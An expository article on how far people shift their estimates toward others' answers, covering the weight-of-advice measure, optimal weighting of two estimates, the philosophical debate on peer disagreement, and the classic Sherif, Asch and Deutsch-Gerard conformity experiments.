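# Compromise and Conformity in Estimation: How Far People Move Toward Other People's Answers

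## How a shift toward another estimate is measured

People who estimate a quantity and then see someone else's estimate usually revise their own, often to a number between the two. Psychologists measure this shift with the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance to the other estimate that the person moves. If someone guesses that a jar holds 150 sweets, learns that a peer guessed 250, and changes the answer to 180, they have moved up by 30 when the peer's guess was 100 higher, so the weight of advice is 0.30.

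Social psychologists have studied such shifts since at least the 1950s, at first mainly as an effect of group pressure. Judgment researchers later studied them to learn how well people use advice. Another person's estimate carries information, so ignoring it may reduce accuracy, but so may copying it without thinking. Researchers need an agreed measure of the shift before they can determine whether the usual shift is the right size and how it affects a group's accuracy.

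### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of the measurements come from one design, which *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (Schultze and Chen, 2025) traces to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. A participant, called the judge, estimates a quantity, sees an estimate from another person, called the advisor, and then gives a final estimate.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran a typical experiment of this kind with 27 students, each alone in a room with a computer. The student saw the names of two European Union capitals, estimated the airline distance between them, and rated their confidence in the estimate from 1 to 7. The student then saw the estimate of an advisor, supposedly someone who had done well in an earlier experiment, before estimating the distance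 again and giving a second confidence rating. Each student did this for 60 pairs of cities, and the five with the most accurate final estimates won cinema vouchers.

The computer in fact invented the advice by raising or lowering the student's own first estimate by between 5% and 75%, which let the experimenters control how far the advice was from that estimate. Other researchers use the real answers of earlier participants, or present the correct answer as advice. Schultze and Chen told their participants that a computer simulated the advisor. The participants estimated the yearly rainfall of 72 Asian cities from up to five imperfect measurements, and the simulated advisor had up to five measurements of its own, so the experimenters knew exactly how much information each had.

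The formula for the weight, which Schultze and Chen take from a 1997 paper by Harvey and Fischer, is the same in all these versions:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (other estimate − initial estimate)

The same relation expresses the final estimate as a weighted average, (1 − w) times the initial estimate plus w times the other one. For the jar of sweets that is 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 250 = 180. The judge did not move if w is 0, averaged the two estimates if it is 0.5, and ended exactly on the advisor's number if it is 1. Researchers usually treat 0.5 as the benchmark, but the thesis chapter *Context of advice* points out that equal weighting is right only when the advice is exactly as reliable as the judge's own estimate.

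Different papers call this fraction, or a closely related measure, "advice taking", "influence", "social information use" or "sensitivity to social influence".

### Keep, compromise, adopt

A judge can respond to another estimate by keeping the initial answer (a weight of 0), by compromising (a weight between 0 and 1) or by adopting the other answer (a weight of 1). Some papers say "stay" or "decline" for keeping and "copy" for adopting.

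An average weight can conceal whether people compromised. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024), judge-advisor studies typically report a mean weight of about 0.3, which may come from a mixture of responses. Suppose ten people each move 30% of the way toward the advisor's answer. Their mean weight is 0.30. The mean is also 0.30 if seven of them keep their own answer and three adopt the advisor's, although nobody has compromised. Finding out how often each response occurs requires experiments that report the whole distribution of weights.

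Advice can have an effect even when its weight is 0. Schultze and colleagues found that students kept their first estimate about 80% of the time when the advice differed from it by only 5%, yet advice that close also raised their confidence the most. The students seem to have taken it as confirmation, which the formula does not measure.

"Conformity" here means giving exactly the same answer as the other person or the majority. Many psychologists use the word for any shift toward others, whatever its size or motive. For example, the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* applies the word both to people who want to be right and to people who want to belong.

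### Wanting to be right and wanting to be accepted

The standard names for those two motives date from *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955), which separated them. Informational influence is the pull to accept what another person says as "evidence about reality". Normative influence is the pull to meet other people's expectations. Meeting them brings approval, and failing to meet them brings friction. Deutsch and Gerard noted that the two influences commonly occur together, but that either can occur without the other. People sometimes voice a view they do not believe, and sometimes believe an opponent they have no wish to please.

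Their experiment tried to vary the normative influence while keeping the information the same. Students at New York University matched the lengths of lines, an easy task, after learning that three other people had all given the same wrong answer. The score was the number of errors in the direction of the others' answers over two series of 18 judgments. Students who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 such errors, while those who sat behind partitions and answered by push-button made 5.92. A third group also sat behind partitions but heard that they formed a team, and that the five most accurate of twenty teams would win theatre tickets. This group made an average of 12.47 errors.

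The jump from 5.92 to 12.47 errors is striking because the prize rewarded correct answers, not agreement. Deutsch and Gerard thought it unlikely that the shared prize had made the other members more careful, and their answers therefore better evidence, since the others had looked equally motivated to answer correctly without a team. Seven of the fifteen team members also mentioned, unprompted, a feeling of obligation to the rest, and nobody in the comparison condition did. The 5.92 errors made behind partitions are harder to interpret as a measure of informational influence, because many students had not understood that their answers were anonymous and some normative pressure probably remained.

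A weight of advice measures how far a person moved but not why. The person who went from 150 to 180 may have thought the peer had a point, or may have been polite. The judge-advisor design removes most reasons to be polite, because the judge usually sits alone, never meets the advisor, and often earns money or a prize for accuracy. Most of the movement in such experiments therefore seems to be informational, but this interpretation is less certain when the other people are in the room.

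### Where the ratio breaks down

The formula divides by the distance between the two estimates, which causes most of its problems. If the advisor gives the same number as the judge, the distance is zero and the weight is undefined. If the judge then repeats that number, nobody can tell whether they kept their own estimate or adopted the advisor's. In *Belief Revision and Delusions*, an experiment with schizophrenia patients and a control group, the advice came from a pool of real estimates, and the researchers had to exclude 2.33% of answers because the two estimates were identical. Schultze and Chen lost only 4 trials, or 0.07%.

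Such exclusions are few but not always random. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, the advice was the correct answer, so the 16 excluded trials were exactly those in which the participant's first estimate was correct.

Nearly equal estimates are a bigger problem than equal ones, because the weight is defined but can take almost any value. If a judge says 150, sees 152 and then rounds to 155, the weight is 5/2, or 2.5, even though the estimate barely changed. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, give a more extreme example, in which an initial value of 5, a social value of 5.001 and a final value of 5.1 produce a weight of 100. A few such trials can dominate an average. Jayles and colleagues therefore kept only weights between −1 and 2, which removed about 5.3% of their data.

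Judges also sometimes overshoot the advice, or move away from it. Researchers deal with these answers in several ways, and the way they choose can change the number they report. For a judge who starts at 150 and sees 250, the possibilities are these:

| Final answer | Weight from the formula | Weight from absolute values | Weight cut off at 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
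| 120 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 270 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1 |

Some papers divide the absolute size of the move by the absolute distance between the two estimates, so a move away from the other estimate, to 120, gets the same weight as a move toward it, to 180. This is not a problem if researchers first discard every answer outside the two estimates, as in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, where 97% of 792 final answers lay inside. More commonly, researchers set weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1.

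Cutting off weights at 0 hides moves away from the advice and can make worthless advice seem influential. Suppose the advice is 100 away from people's first answers, and those who reconsider merely waver, half moving 10 toward the advice and half moving 10 away. Their weights are 0.10 and −0.10, so the true average is 0. After the cutoff, the negative weights count as 0 and the average becomes 0.05. Schultze and Chen wanted to know whether judges would still follow an advisor who, on some trials, had no measurements and picked a number at random, so they moved the lower limit to −1.

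Cutting weights off at 1 has the opposite effect and lowers the average, because it shrinks overshoots. The net effect of the two cuts depends on the data. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, asked 69 people to forecast municipal figures with advice labelled as coming from a human expert or one of two AI systems. Cutting off the weights lowered the average for the human expert from 0.44 to 0.42 and left the averages for the two AI sources unchanged at 0.38 and 0.41. So the upward bias is mainly a risk when the true weight is close to 0. With ordinary, useful advice, the cuts make little difference, partly because few answers fall outside the range. Schultze and colleagues put the share at under 5%, and *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives about 6% for overshoots in earlier studies.

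A different remedy is to stop averaging ratios. Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, argue that the ratio is simple to compute but poses several measurement problems, and propose to estimate the weight by regression instead. The equation, as set out on their earlier poster *Novel Insights Into the Wisdom of Crowds by Process-Consistent Modeling* (2023), is the weighted average from above with an error term added:

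final estimate = w × advice + (1 − w) × initial estimate + error

The computer finds the w that best fits all the trials, and w may differ between people and between questions. Liu and Sinchaisri used a simpler version with a single w for each source. They show that, before any limits are placed on w, the regression weight is an average of the individual ratios in which each trial counts in proportion to the square of its distance.

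Suppose that on one trial the advice is 100 away from the judge's first estimate and the judge moves 30 toward it, a ratio of 0.30. On another, the advice is 2 away and the judge moves 5, a ratio of 2.5. The plain average is 1.40, which is close to neither ratio. The regression gives (100 × 30 + 2 × 5) / (100² + 2²), or about 0.30, because it gives distant advice much more weight. If people treat distant advice differently from near advice, this single number mostly describes how they respond to distant advice.

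### Linear and logarithmic scales

These measures depend on what counts as halfway, which is not obvious for large quantities. The arithmetic midpoint between 100 and 10,000 is 5,050. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps represent multiplication by the same factor, the midpoint is 1,000, because it is ten times the lower number and a tenth of the higher one.

If a person first says 100, sees another person's answer of 10,000 and settles on 1,000, the weight on the linear scale is 900/9,900, or 0.09, and the person looks stubborn. If the person instead starts at 10,000, sees 100 and settles on 1,000, the linear weight is 0.91 and the person seems to have nearly copied the other answer. On the logarithmic scale, the weight is 0.50 in both cases. If the person who started at 100 had settled on 5,050, the weight would be 0.50 on the linear scale and 0.85 on the logarithmic one.

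Jayles and colleagues asked 216 students about moderately large to very large quantities. They work with logarithms throughout, as did some of the same researchers in three earlier experiments of the same type. They chose logarithms because people tend to think about large numbers in orders of magnitude, and because raw estimates of such quantities have a long tail of very high values, whereas their logarithms spread roughly evenly around the centre. When a student saw several estimates at once, Jayles and colleagues treated the average of the estimates' logarithms as the single "other estimate". Adoption therefore almost disappears from the data, because a final answer is very unlikely to exactly match an average that the student never saw.

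Judge-advisor experiments mostly calculate the weight on a linear scale, which makes little difference for many of their questions. In the jar of sweets example, the weight is 0.30 on the linear scale and 0.36 on the logarithmic one. For a judge who dates an event to 1850, sees 1900 and answers 1875, the two weights agree to within 0.01. The difference becomes large when the estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. In those cases, a finding that people give too little weight to others may partly reflect the scale used to calculate it.

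## How far an accurate estimator would move

Whether a typical weight of 0.3 is too low depends on the size of each person's usual errors.

### The best weight for two estimates

Suppose a judge and an advisor estimate the same quantity. Assume that both are unbiased, meaning their errors average out to zero over many questions. Assume also that their errors are independent, so the advisor is no more likely to guess high when the judge does. The two can then differ only in their error variance, the average squared distance of their estimates from the truth. Let J be the judge's error variance and A the advisor's.

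If the judge puts a weight of w on the advice, the error of the final estimate is (1 − w) times the judge's error plus w times the advisor's. Squaring this and averaging over many questions gives

error variance of the final estimate = (1 − w)²J + w²A

There is no term for the product of the two errors, because independent errors multiply to zero on average. As w rises, the first term falls and the second grows. The total is lowest where the two changes cancel, at (1 − w)J = wA, so

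best weight of advice = J / (J + A)

The judge's own error variance is the numerator of the best weight on the advice, so a less reliable judge should move further. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) work out two cases in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*. The best weight is 0.5 if the two variances are equal, and 0.75 if the judge's variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1.

In an example of the second case, a judge has one measurement of a city's rainfall, and an advisor has averaged three equally good ones, so their error variances are in the ratio 3 to 1. If the judge moves 75% of the way to the advisor's estimate, the result is the plain average of all four measurements. Its error variance is 75% of the advisor's, so combining the two estimates is more accurate than copying the advisor's.

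The rule is older than research on advice. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) credits it to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on combining pairs of forecasts. Bednarik and Schultze derive it by assuming normally distributed errors, but *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) derives it without that assumption. That manuscript also extends the rule to larger groups, where each person's weight is proportional to 1 divided by their error variance.

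### Errors that two people share

Two people who read the same newspapers or learned the same wrong fact will tend to err together. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) gives the Bates and Granger weights for any number of forecasts with correlated errors. For two people they reduce to

best weight of advice = (J − C) / (J + A − 2C)

where C is the average product of the two errors, which equals their correlation times the square root of J × A.

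When two people are equally reliable, the best weight is still 0.5 at any correlation between their errors below 1, but averaging helps less as the correlation rises. Averaging two estimates with independent errors halves the error variance, while averaging two whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only a quarter.

If one person is more reliable, correlation between the two people's errors shifts the best weight toward that person. With error variances of 3 for the judge and 1 for the advisor, a correlation of 0.3 raises the best weight on the advisor from 0.75 to 0.84, and a correlation of 0.58 raises it to 1, where the judge's estimate adds nothing. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) proves that, in general, a combination beats both forecasts only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation (the square root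 of the error variance) to the larger.

Above that limit, the formula gives a weight greater than 1, so the judge should overshoot the advice. If both people usually err in the same direction and the judge errs further, a judge who starts above the advisor has reason to think the advisor is too high as well. Overshooting is risky in practice, though, and *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) warns that combinations that subtract one estimate from another can be unstable.

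A shared bias, by contrast, doesn't change the best weight. If everybody overestimates the sweets in a jar by 20 on average, any weighted average of their estimates is also 20 too high on average, so no weight removes the bias. The bias only makes the benefit of averaging look smaller. If two people each have an error variance of 400 and a bias of 20, the average squared error of each is 400 + 20², or 800. Averaging their estimates reduces it to 200 + 400, or 600, a drop of a quarter instead of the half it would be without the bias.

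*Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) uses the term "bracketing" for two estimates that fall on different sides of the truth. When two estimates bracket the truth, their midpoint has a smaller error than the two people make on average. If the estimates are 150 and 250 and the truth is 210, the two people miss by 60 and 40, or 50 on average, while the midpoint of 200 misses by only 10. When both estimates fall on the same side of the truth, the midpoint's error equals their average error. If the truth is 300, for example, the two people miss by 150 and 50, or 100 on average, and the midpoint also misses by 100.

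All of this assumes that the best answer is some weighted average. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) argues that a weighted average of different forecasts is always suboptimal, because it fails to pool the forecasters' information. Suppose two forecasters know that a town's temperature averages 20 degrees on a certain date. Each has a separate clue pointing to 28, and each cautiously goes halfway and forecasts 24. Their average is also 24, but someone who had both clues, and trusted each as much as the usual temperature, would forecast (20 + 28 + 28)/3, or about 25.3. Satopää and Ungar therefore recommend pushing the average away from the usual value. Their objection matters most when people have already pulled their estimates toward a common background figure. The simpler rule of averaging assumes that estimates scatter around the truth, which seems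 fair for many guesses about distances or dates but probably not all.

### Why a small move earns most of the gain

A judge can get most of the possible gain in accuracy without finding the best weight exactly. If judge and advisor are equally reliable, giving the advice a weight of 0.3 leaves 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the judge's original error variance, while the best weight, 0.5, leaves 50%. Moving 30% of the way therefore removes 42 of the 50 percentage points that can be removed, or 84% of the possible gain. The typical size of an error (the square root of the variance) falls by 24% instead of 29%.

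The following table applies the same calculation to three advisors. The entries are the share of the judge's original error variance that remains.

| Weight of advice | Advisor's variance one third of the judge's | Equal variances | Advisor's variance three times the judge's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 52% | 58% | 76% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 63% | 175% |
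| 1 | 33% | 100% | 300% |

Plotted against the weight, the remaining error variance is a parabola with its lowest point at the best weight, so small deviations cost very little:

share of the possible gain = 1 − ((w − best weight) / best weight)²

By the same formula, any weight between zero and twice the best weight improves the judge's accuracy, and any larger weight reduces it. Someone who always averages therefore gains only from advisors whose error variance is less than three times their own, while someone who always moves 30% gains from advisors up to about 5.7 times their own variance. Moving only 30% loses 36% of the possible gain when the advisor's variance is one third of the judge's, but it gives some protection against bad advisors.

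That makes the usual 0.3 look fairly sensible, but only if people move 30% of the way each time. If 0.3 is the average of seven people who keep their own estimate and three who adopt the advisor's, there may be no gain. When judges and advisors are equally reliable and people choose between the two estimates at random, the average error variance does not fall, because everyone ends up with a single person's estimate. People who choose one estimate can gain only by recognising which is better.

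### Averaging or choosing the better estimate

In 2009 Jack Soll and Richard Larrick published the PAR model, which describes when to average two estimates and when to choose the one that seems more accurate, whether one's own or the other person's. Bednarik and Schultze explain that the better strategy depends on three quantities. P is the probability that the judge detects which person is the better estimator, A is the difference in ability, and R is the redundancy of the two estimates, or how much information they have in common.

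The effect of each quantity is easy to work out with squared errors, although Soll and Larrick used average absolute errors. If the two people's errors are independent, with variance 1 for the better person and v for the worse, averaging their answers gives an error variance of (1 + v)/4. Choosing one answer gives a variance of 1 if the judge picks the better person and v otherwise.

If v, the ratio of the less accurate person's mean squared error to the more accurate person's, is below 3, averaging the two answers has a lower squared error than always choosing the more accurate person's. At v = 5, averaging has 1.5 times the more accurate person's squared error, and choosing does better only if the judge picks the right person more than 87.5% of the time. That threshold falls to about 82% for absolute error, which gives large mistakes less weight. A judge who picks correctly less than 75%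 of the time does better in squared error by averaging, however large the difference in ability.

Correlated errors favour choosing one estimate over averaging the two. If the correlation is 0.5, a judge who can always identify the better person should choose that person's estimate once v exceeds about 1.7. A shared bias also favours choosing, because the two estimates then fall on opposite sides of the truth less often, so averaging cancels less error.

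Soll and Larrick concluded that averaging is the better strategy in most situations. Choosing one person's estimate is better when the difference in ability is large and easy to see, especially if the two people share a bias. For example, two students guessing the distance between cities should probably average their guesses, but a patient with estimates of a safe dose from a doctor and a neighbour should use the doctor's.

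### Weighting with a mistaken view of who is better

The PAR model allows only weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, but judges in Soll and Larrick's experiments used weights between these values more than 30% of the time. Bednarik and Schultze added this third strategy, weighting, and asked how well it works when the judge is wrong about the two people's abilities.

They describe the real difference with m, the advisor's error variance divided by the judge's. The judge perceives this ratio as p × m, so p = 1 is a perfect assessment and p = 3 means that judges overrate themselves threefold relative to the advisor. A judge who weights by perceived reliability puts a weight of 1/(1 + pm) on the advice. The shares of the judge's original error variance that remain are

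- weighting: m(1 + p²m) / (1 + pm)²
- averaging: (1 + m) / 4
- choosing: m if pm is below 1 (the judge adopts the advice), otherwise 1

For judges who overrate themselves threefold, the formulas give these results:

| Advisor's variance relative to the judge's (m) | Best possible | Weighting | Averaging | Choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 17% | 22% | 30% | 20% |
| 1/2 | 33% | 44% | 38% | 100% |
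| 1 | 50% | 63% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 84% | 100% | 100% |

Averaging wins in the middle, where the two people are similar and the judge's inflated self-image does the most damage. Weighting wins when the advisor really is much worse. In the top row choosing comes out slightly ahead, because the judge sees that the advisor is better but badly underestimates by how much. Bednarik and Schultze found that choosing beats weighting only in cases of this kind. (They describe a ratio they call k as favouring weighting when it is above 1. But k is the error variance that weighting leaves divided by what the other strategy leaves, so it favours weighting when it is below 1.)

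A judge who weights imperfectly still beats averaging whenever the chosen weight is closer to the best weight than 0.5 is, because the error curve is a symmetrical parabola. If the best weight is 0.75, any weight between 0.5 and 1 beats averaging. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* proves a related result for groups of any size: if everyone's weight lies between an equal share and their best weight, the group beats plain averaging.

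Bednarik and Schultze also tested a judge who switches between strategies, averaging when the two people seem similarly accurate and choosing one estimate when their accuracy seems very different. Averaging is as good as keeping one's own estimate when (1 + m)/4 = 1, which gives m = 3, and as good as adopting the advice when (1 + m)/4 = m, which gives m = 1/3. The judge should therefore average unless one error variance seems more than three times the other. At that threshold, one person's typical error is only about 1.7 times the other's.

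Switching to the estimate of whoever seems more reliable works well if the judge sees the ratio of error variances correctly, but can add a lot of error if not. Suppose the judge and advisor are equally reliable, but the judge believes the advisor's error variance is four times as large as the judge's own. A judge who switches ignores the advice and keeps 100% of the original error variance. A judge who weights the two estimates using the same mistaken belief puts 0.2 on the advice and keeps 68%. Bednarik and Schultze found weighting superior in a wide range of situations, mainly because choosing the wrong person increases error so much.

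This seems to conflict with a familiar result in forecasting, where plain averages often beat carefully weighted ones. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) discusses one explanation, which is that forecasters have to estimate the best weights from past errors, and their estimates can be further from the true best weights than equal weights are. Bednarik and Schultze reply that a judge with one advisor has only a single ratio to estimate, so such errors have less chance to build up. This is reasonable, but their model assumes independent and unbiased estimates, and it cannot establish how large p is for real people. If p is large and advisors are mostly peers, averaging is still safer.

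### When two peers disagree

Philosophers have debated a similar question, which is how much you should change your mind when an epistemic peer disagrees with you. Most of this debate has taken place in the 21st century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Kelly (2006) takes the term "epistemic peer" from the philosopher Gary Gutting and uses it for people who are equal both in general intellectual virtues, such as intelligence and honesty, and in their exposure to the evidence and arguments on the question.

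Adam Elga and David Christensen defend the equal weight view, which holds that you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. Kelly (2011) rejects this view in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* but presents the case for it fairly. Two people have thermometers that have been equally reliable, and one shows 68 degrees while the other shows 72. It would be silly for either person to favor a reading just because it came from their own thermometer, and the same seems to hold for the opinions of two equally reliable people.

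For the thermometers, equal weight gives 70 degrees, the same answer as the formula for equal variances. This holds even if the errors are correlated, as they may well be among people who share their evidence. But the philosophers' view is about degrees of confidence, and splitting the difference in confidence is not always the same as averaging two estimates. In one of Christensen's examples, two friends work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. They should become about equally confident in the two answers, but neither has much reason to believe the share is $44.

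Kelly's main objection is that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two peers study the same evidence about a hypothesis. One gives it a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2, which is what the evidence supports. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly accepts that the person at 0.2 should move somewhat, but finds it implausible that someone who read the evidence correctly should move as far as someone who misread it.

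The problem is worse if both peers are wrong. Suppose the evidence supports 0.3, but they arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. After splitting the difference they both hold 0.8, and the equal weight view seems to make this the reasonable opinion, although neither had good grounds for anything like it. Kelly then applies the argument to a single person. If two peers' opinions completely replace the evidence, it is hard to see why one person's opinion should not do so too, and then anything a generally competent person believed would be reasonable.

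Kelly instead proposes the total evidence view, on which what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and your peers' opinions. A mathematician who has a valid proof should lose some confidence if a colleague rejects it, and more if every colleague does, but the proof still counts. With enough peers, their opinions outweigh almost any other evidence, and Kelly's view then gives nearly the same advice as the equal weight view.

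Defenders of equal weight can reply that splitting the difference is necessary but not sufficient for a reasonable opinion, so two peers who both misread the evidence do not become reasonable by moving to the midpoint. Kelly answers that this gives an odd result in the earlier case of peers at 0.8 and 0.2. After they talk, both have the same evidence and the same confidence of 0.5, yet one would be reasonable and the other would not.

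Christensen replies that when you work out which of you has probably made a mistake, you should not rely on the reasoning in dispute. Otherwise anyone could dismiss a peer by saying "the evidence supports my view, so you must have misread it", and people who have misread the evidence can say this as sincerely as people who have read it correctly. Kelly grants that people are imperfect judges of whether they have reasoned well, but holds that they have some ability to tell. Others accept the uncomfortable consequences of equal weight. Jonathan Matheson, whose book is the subject of Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, is willing to accept that disagreement should leave us sceptical about many of our opinions.

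Much of the dispute seems to be about whether your first opinion already reflects everything you could learn from the evidence. If it does, using the evidence again after you hear a peer's opinion would count it twice. Going back to the evidence can still help, though, if you may have misread it. The formula for the best weight does not settle this, because it assumes that the judge has only the two estimates and a general idea of how reliable each person is.

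### What an experiment can test

An experiment can measure whether people can tell, case by case, when they are the one who has made the mistake. Suppose two people are equally reliable overall, but on each question one of them, at random, has an error variance of 1 and the other a variance of 3. If they can't tell whose estimate is better, they should average every time, which gives a variance of 1. If they can tell, they should put a weight of 0.75 on the better estimate, which reduces the variance to 0.75. Judges who keep their estimates mostly when they are right, and move mostly when they are wrong, can therefore do better than equal weighting. Finding that judges do this would support Kelly's claim that good reasoning is partly visible to the person doing it. If judges' firmness were unrelated to their accuracy, Christensen's worry would look stronger.

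Experiments of this kind cannot show what a person ought to believe in a single case. A policy that is accurate on average may still be unreasonable for someone who has a valid proof, and someone who reasons well from misleading evidence will reach a wrong answer. Researchers can score answers against the truth, but philosophers disagree about whether accuracy over many cases is the right standard for judging one opinion.

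In most judge-advisor experiments, the two people are also not peers in Kelly's sense. They usually draw on different memories rather than sharing all their evidence, and the judge often knows little about how reliable the advisor is. So a weight of 0.3 does not show that people reject the equal weight view, because they may doubt that the stranger is as reliable as they are. To test the view more directly, an experimenter would have to give both people the same evidence and show them that their past records match.

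## Sherif's moving light and Asch's lines

In each of two classic experiments, everyone saw the same evidence, but the results look very different. In 1935 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif reported that people who judged an uncertain distance together settled on a common value, which is the standard example of compromise. In the 1950s Solomon Asch found the standard example of conformity, when many people named an obviously wrong line after hearing a whole group name it.

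### A light that only seems to move

Sherif's participants sat in a dark room and watched a small point of light. The light was fixed, but a fixed light appears to drift when nothing else is visible, an illusion called the autokinetic effect. The participants repeatedly estimated how far it had moved. People tested alone soon settled into a narrow range of answers around a personal standard, which differed from person to person.

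Sherif then had people call out their estimates in groups of two or three. Over several sessions their answers converged until each group had its own standard. The answers converged more closely when people started in a group than when they had first formed a standard alone. When group members later judged the light by themselves, they mostly kept to the group's standard.

People can converge like this while giving each other's answers very little weight. If two people each move only 5% of the way toward the other's latest answer, the gap between them shrinks by a tenth each round, and after 20 rounds only about 12% of it is left.

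Agreement did not bring the groups closer to the truth, because the true distance was zero and all the estimates were too high.

The group's standard persisted, which suggests that people had come to believe it. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* accordingly associates Sherif with "private acceptance" and Asch with "public compliance". But habit may explain part of the persistence, since someone who has given similar answers many times may keep giving them.

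### A majority that names the wrong line

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956) gives the full account of Asch's main experiment. Seven to nine young men sat in a classroom and said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. All but one were working for the experimenter. The remaining student did not know this and answered next to last. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, called the critical trials, the others all chose the same wrong line, which differed from the standard by ¾ inch to 1¾ inches.

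The 123 students tested in this way gave wrong answers on 36.8% of the critical trials. A control group of 37 students, who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, gave wrong answers less than 1% of the time. Of the 123 students, 29 never yielded and 6 answered wrongly on all 12 critical trials.

The average describes few of these students well. About half made three errors or fewer, while the 35 who made eight or more accounted for 62% of all the errors.

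Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) reports that a single opponent had almost no effect, with subjects making errors on only 3.6% of critical trials. The error rate rose to 13.6% with two opponents and 31.8% with three, but larger majorities added little.

A single dissenter greatly weakened the majority's influence. When one other person answered correctly throughout, students made only a quarter as many errors. A dissenter who was also wrong could help about as much. When the majority chose the less wrong of the two wrong lines and the dissenter chose the worse one, errors fell to 9%.

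When the majority chose the worse of the two wrong lines and a dissenter chose the less wrong one, the majority's effect fell by only about a third. Most of the remaining errors matched the dissenter's line, perhaps because students found it easier to give a wrong answer that somebody else had also given.

The partner's support reduced errors only while it continued. In one version, the partner answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority. Of the 27 students, 18 made no errors while they had support, but after the partner switched, the students' errors rose to about the level found with a unanimous majority.

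### The answers between the truth and the majority

Asch's students sometimes compromised too. On four of the critical trials, the majority chose the line that differed most in length from the correct one, and the third line was between the two in length. Asch counted 178 errors on these trials, and in 49 of them the student chose the middle line. Of the 492 answers on these trials, 64% were correct, 10% were compromises and 26% matched the majority.

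Careless mistakes do not explain the compromises. On two other trials, the majority again chose the worst line, but the remaining wrong line lay on the other side of the correct one. Students made 81 errors on these trials but chose that line only once.

Students also had little room to compromise. If we treat the correct line as the student's initial estimate, choosing the middle line meant a weight of 0.60 when the standard was 3 inches long and 0.71 when it was 8 inches. A student who wanted to move 30% of the way had no line to choose. Some students counted as independent may therefore have shifted slightly toward the majority, and some counted as conforming might have stopped short of the majority's answer if they could.

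When Asch removed the third line, ten of the 17 students made two errors or fewer, six made ten or more, and only one fell in between. The group was small and Asch could not explain the split, but it fits the idea that people look more extreme when they have fewer possible answers.

Students also compromised less often when the majority's error was larger. In another variation, 18 students judged whether a line was longer than, shorter than or equal to the standard. The majority called longer lines shorter and shorter lines longer, so "equal" was the compromise. Students gave this answer 34 times when the line differed from the standard by a quarter of an inch, 11 times when it differed by half an inch and once when it differed by three quarters.

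Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, combined Asch's social setting with a continuous answer. Twenty-one women matched the shade of a grey square to a number between 1 and 99. When they heard no other answers, they were off by 1.42 points on average. On some trials, three women working for the experimenters first gave answers that were about 15 points off. When the participants also had to answer aloud, they shifted 4.33 points toward the others' answers, a weight of about 0.29.

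That is close to the usual weight in judge-advisor experiments, even though the truth was easy to see. Under the kind of pressure Asch used, participants moved only part of the way on average, as in Sherif's groups. Much of the contrast between compromise and conformity may therefore come from the choice of answers people were offered. This is uncertain, because an average shift of 4.33 points could also occur if participants fully adopted the group's answer in a few cases and kept their own in many others.

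### How much the uncertainty matters

Sherif's participants had no good way to check their answers, while Asch's could look at the lines. Making the right answer less obvious seems to increase the influence of others. In Asch's variation with a single comparison line, wrong answers rose from 26% when the lines differed by three quarters of an inch to 57% when they differed by a quarter of an inch.

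Deutsch and Gerard tested the same idea by removing the lines before anyone answered. Across all versions of their experiment, students averaged 2.60 errors from memory and 2.20 with the lines in view. The effect is modest, perhaps because students could still remember the lines after three seconds.

Yet some students followed the majority even when the correct answer was obvious. Asch kept increasing the difference between the lines in the hope that every student would reject the majority's answer, but some still yielded when the lines differed by seven inches.

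### Answering in private

If people go along with a majority only to avoid standing out, they should stop when nobody can hear their answer. Asch tested this with 14 students who arrived "late" and had to write their answers down while the others spoke. Their error rate was 12.5%, about a third of the rate in the main experiment. On the trials where the majority chose the worst line, the students always chose the less wrong line when they made an error, but they made only ten errors, too few to support much of a conclusion.

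Sowden and colleagues found a similar drop within the same people. When participants typed their answers after hearing the others speak, the shift toward the others fell from 4.33 points to 1.53, or a weight of about 0.10. In both experiments, about two thirds of the influence disappeared when people answered in private. The partitions in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment reduced errors by only about a sixth, but many of the students had not realised that their answers were anonymous.

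The influence that remains when people answer privately is probably mostly informational, but some of it may still be social. Thirteen of Asch's 14 students assumed that the experimenter would compare their written answers with the majority's.

In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, writing an answer down before hearing the others reduced errors more than the partitions did. Among students who sat face to face, it reduced the average number of errors from 7.08 to 1.67, even though they did not sign the sheet and knew that nobody would collect it. Behind partitions, writing the answer on an erasable pad reduced errors from 5.92 to 3.90. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students who wrote on paper still felt that others could see their answers.

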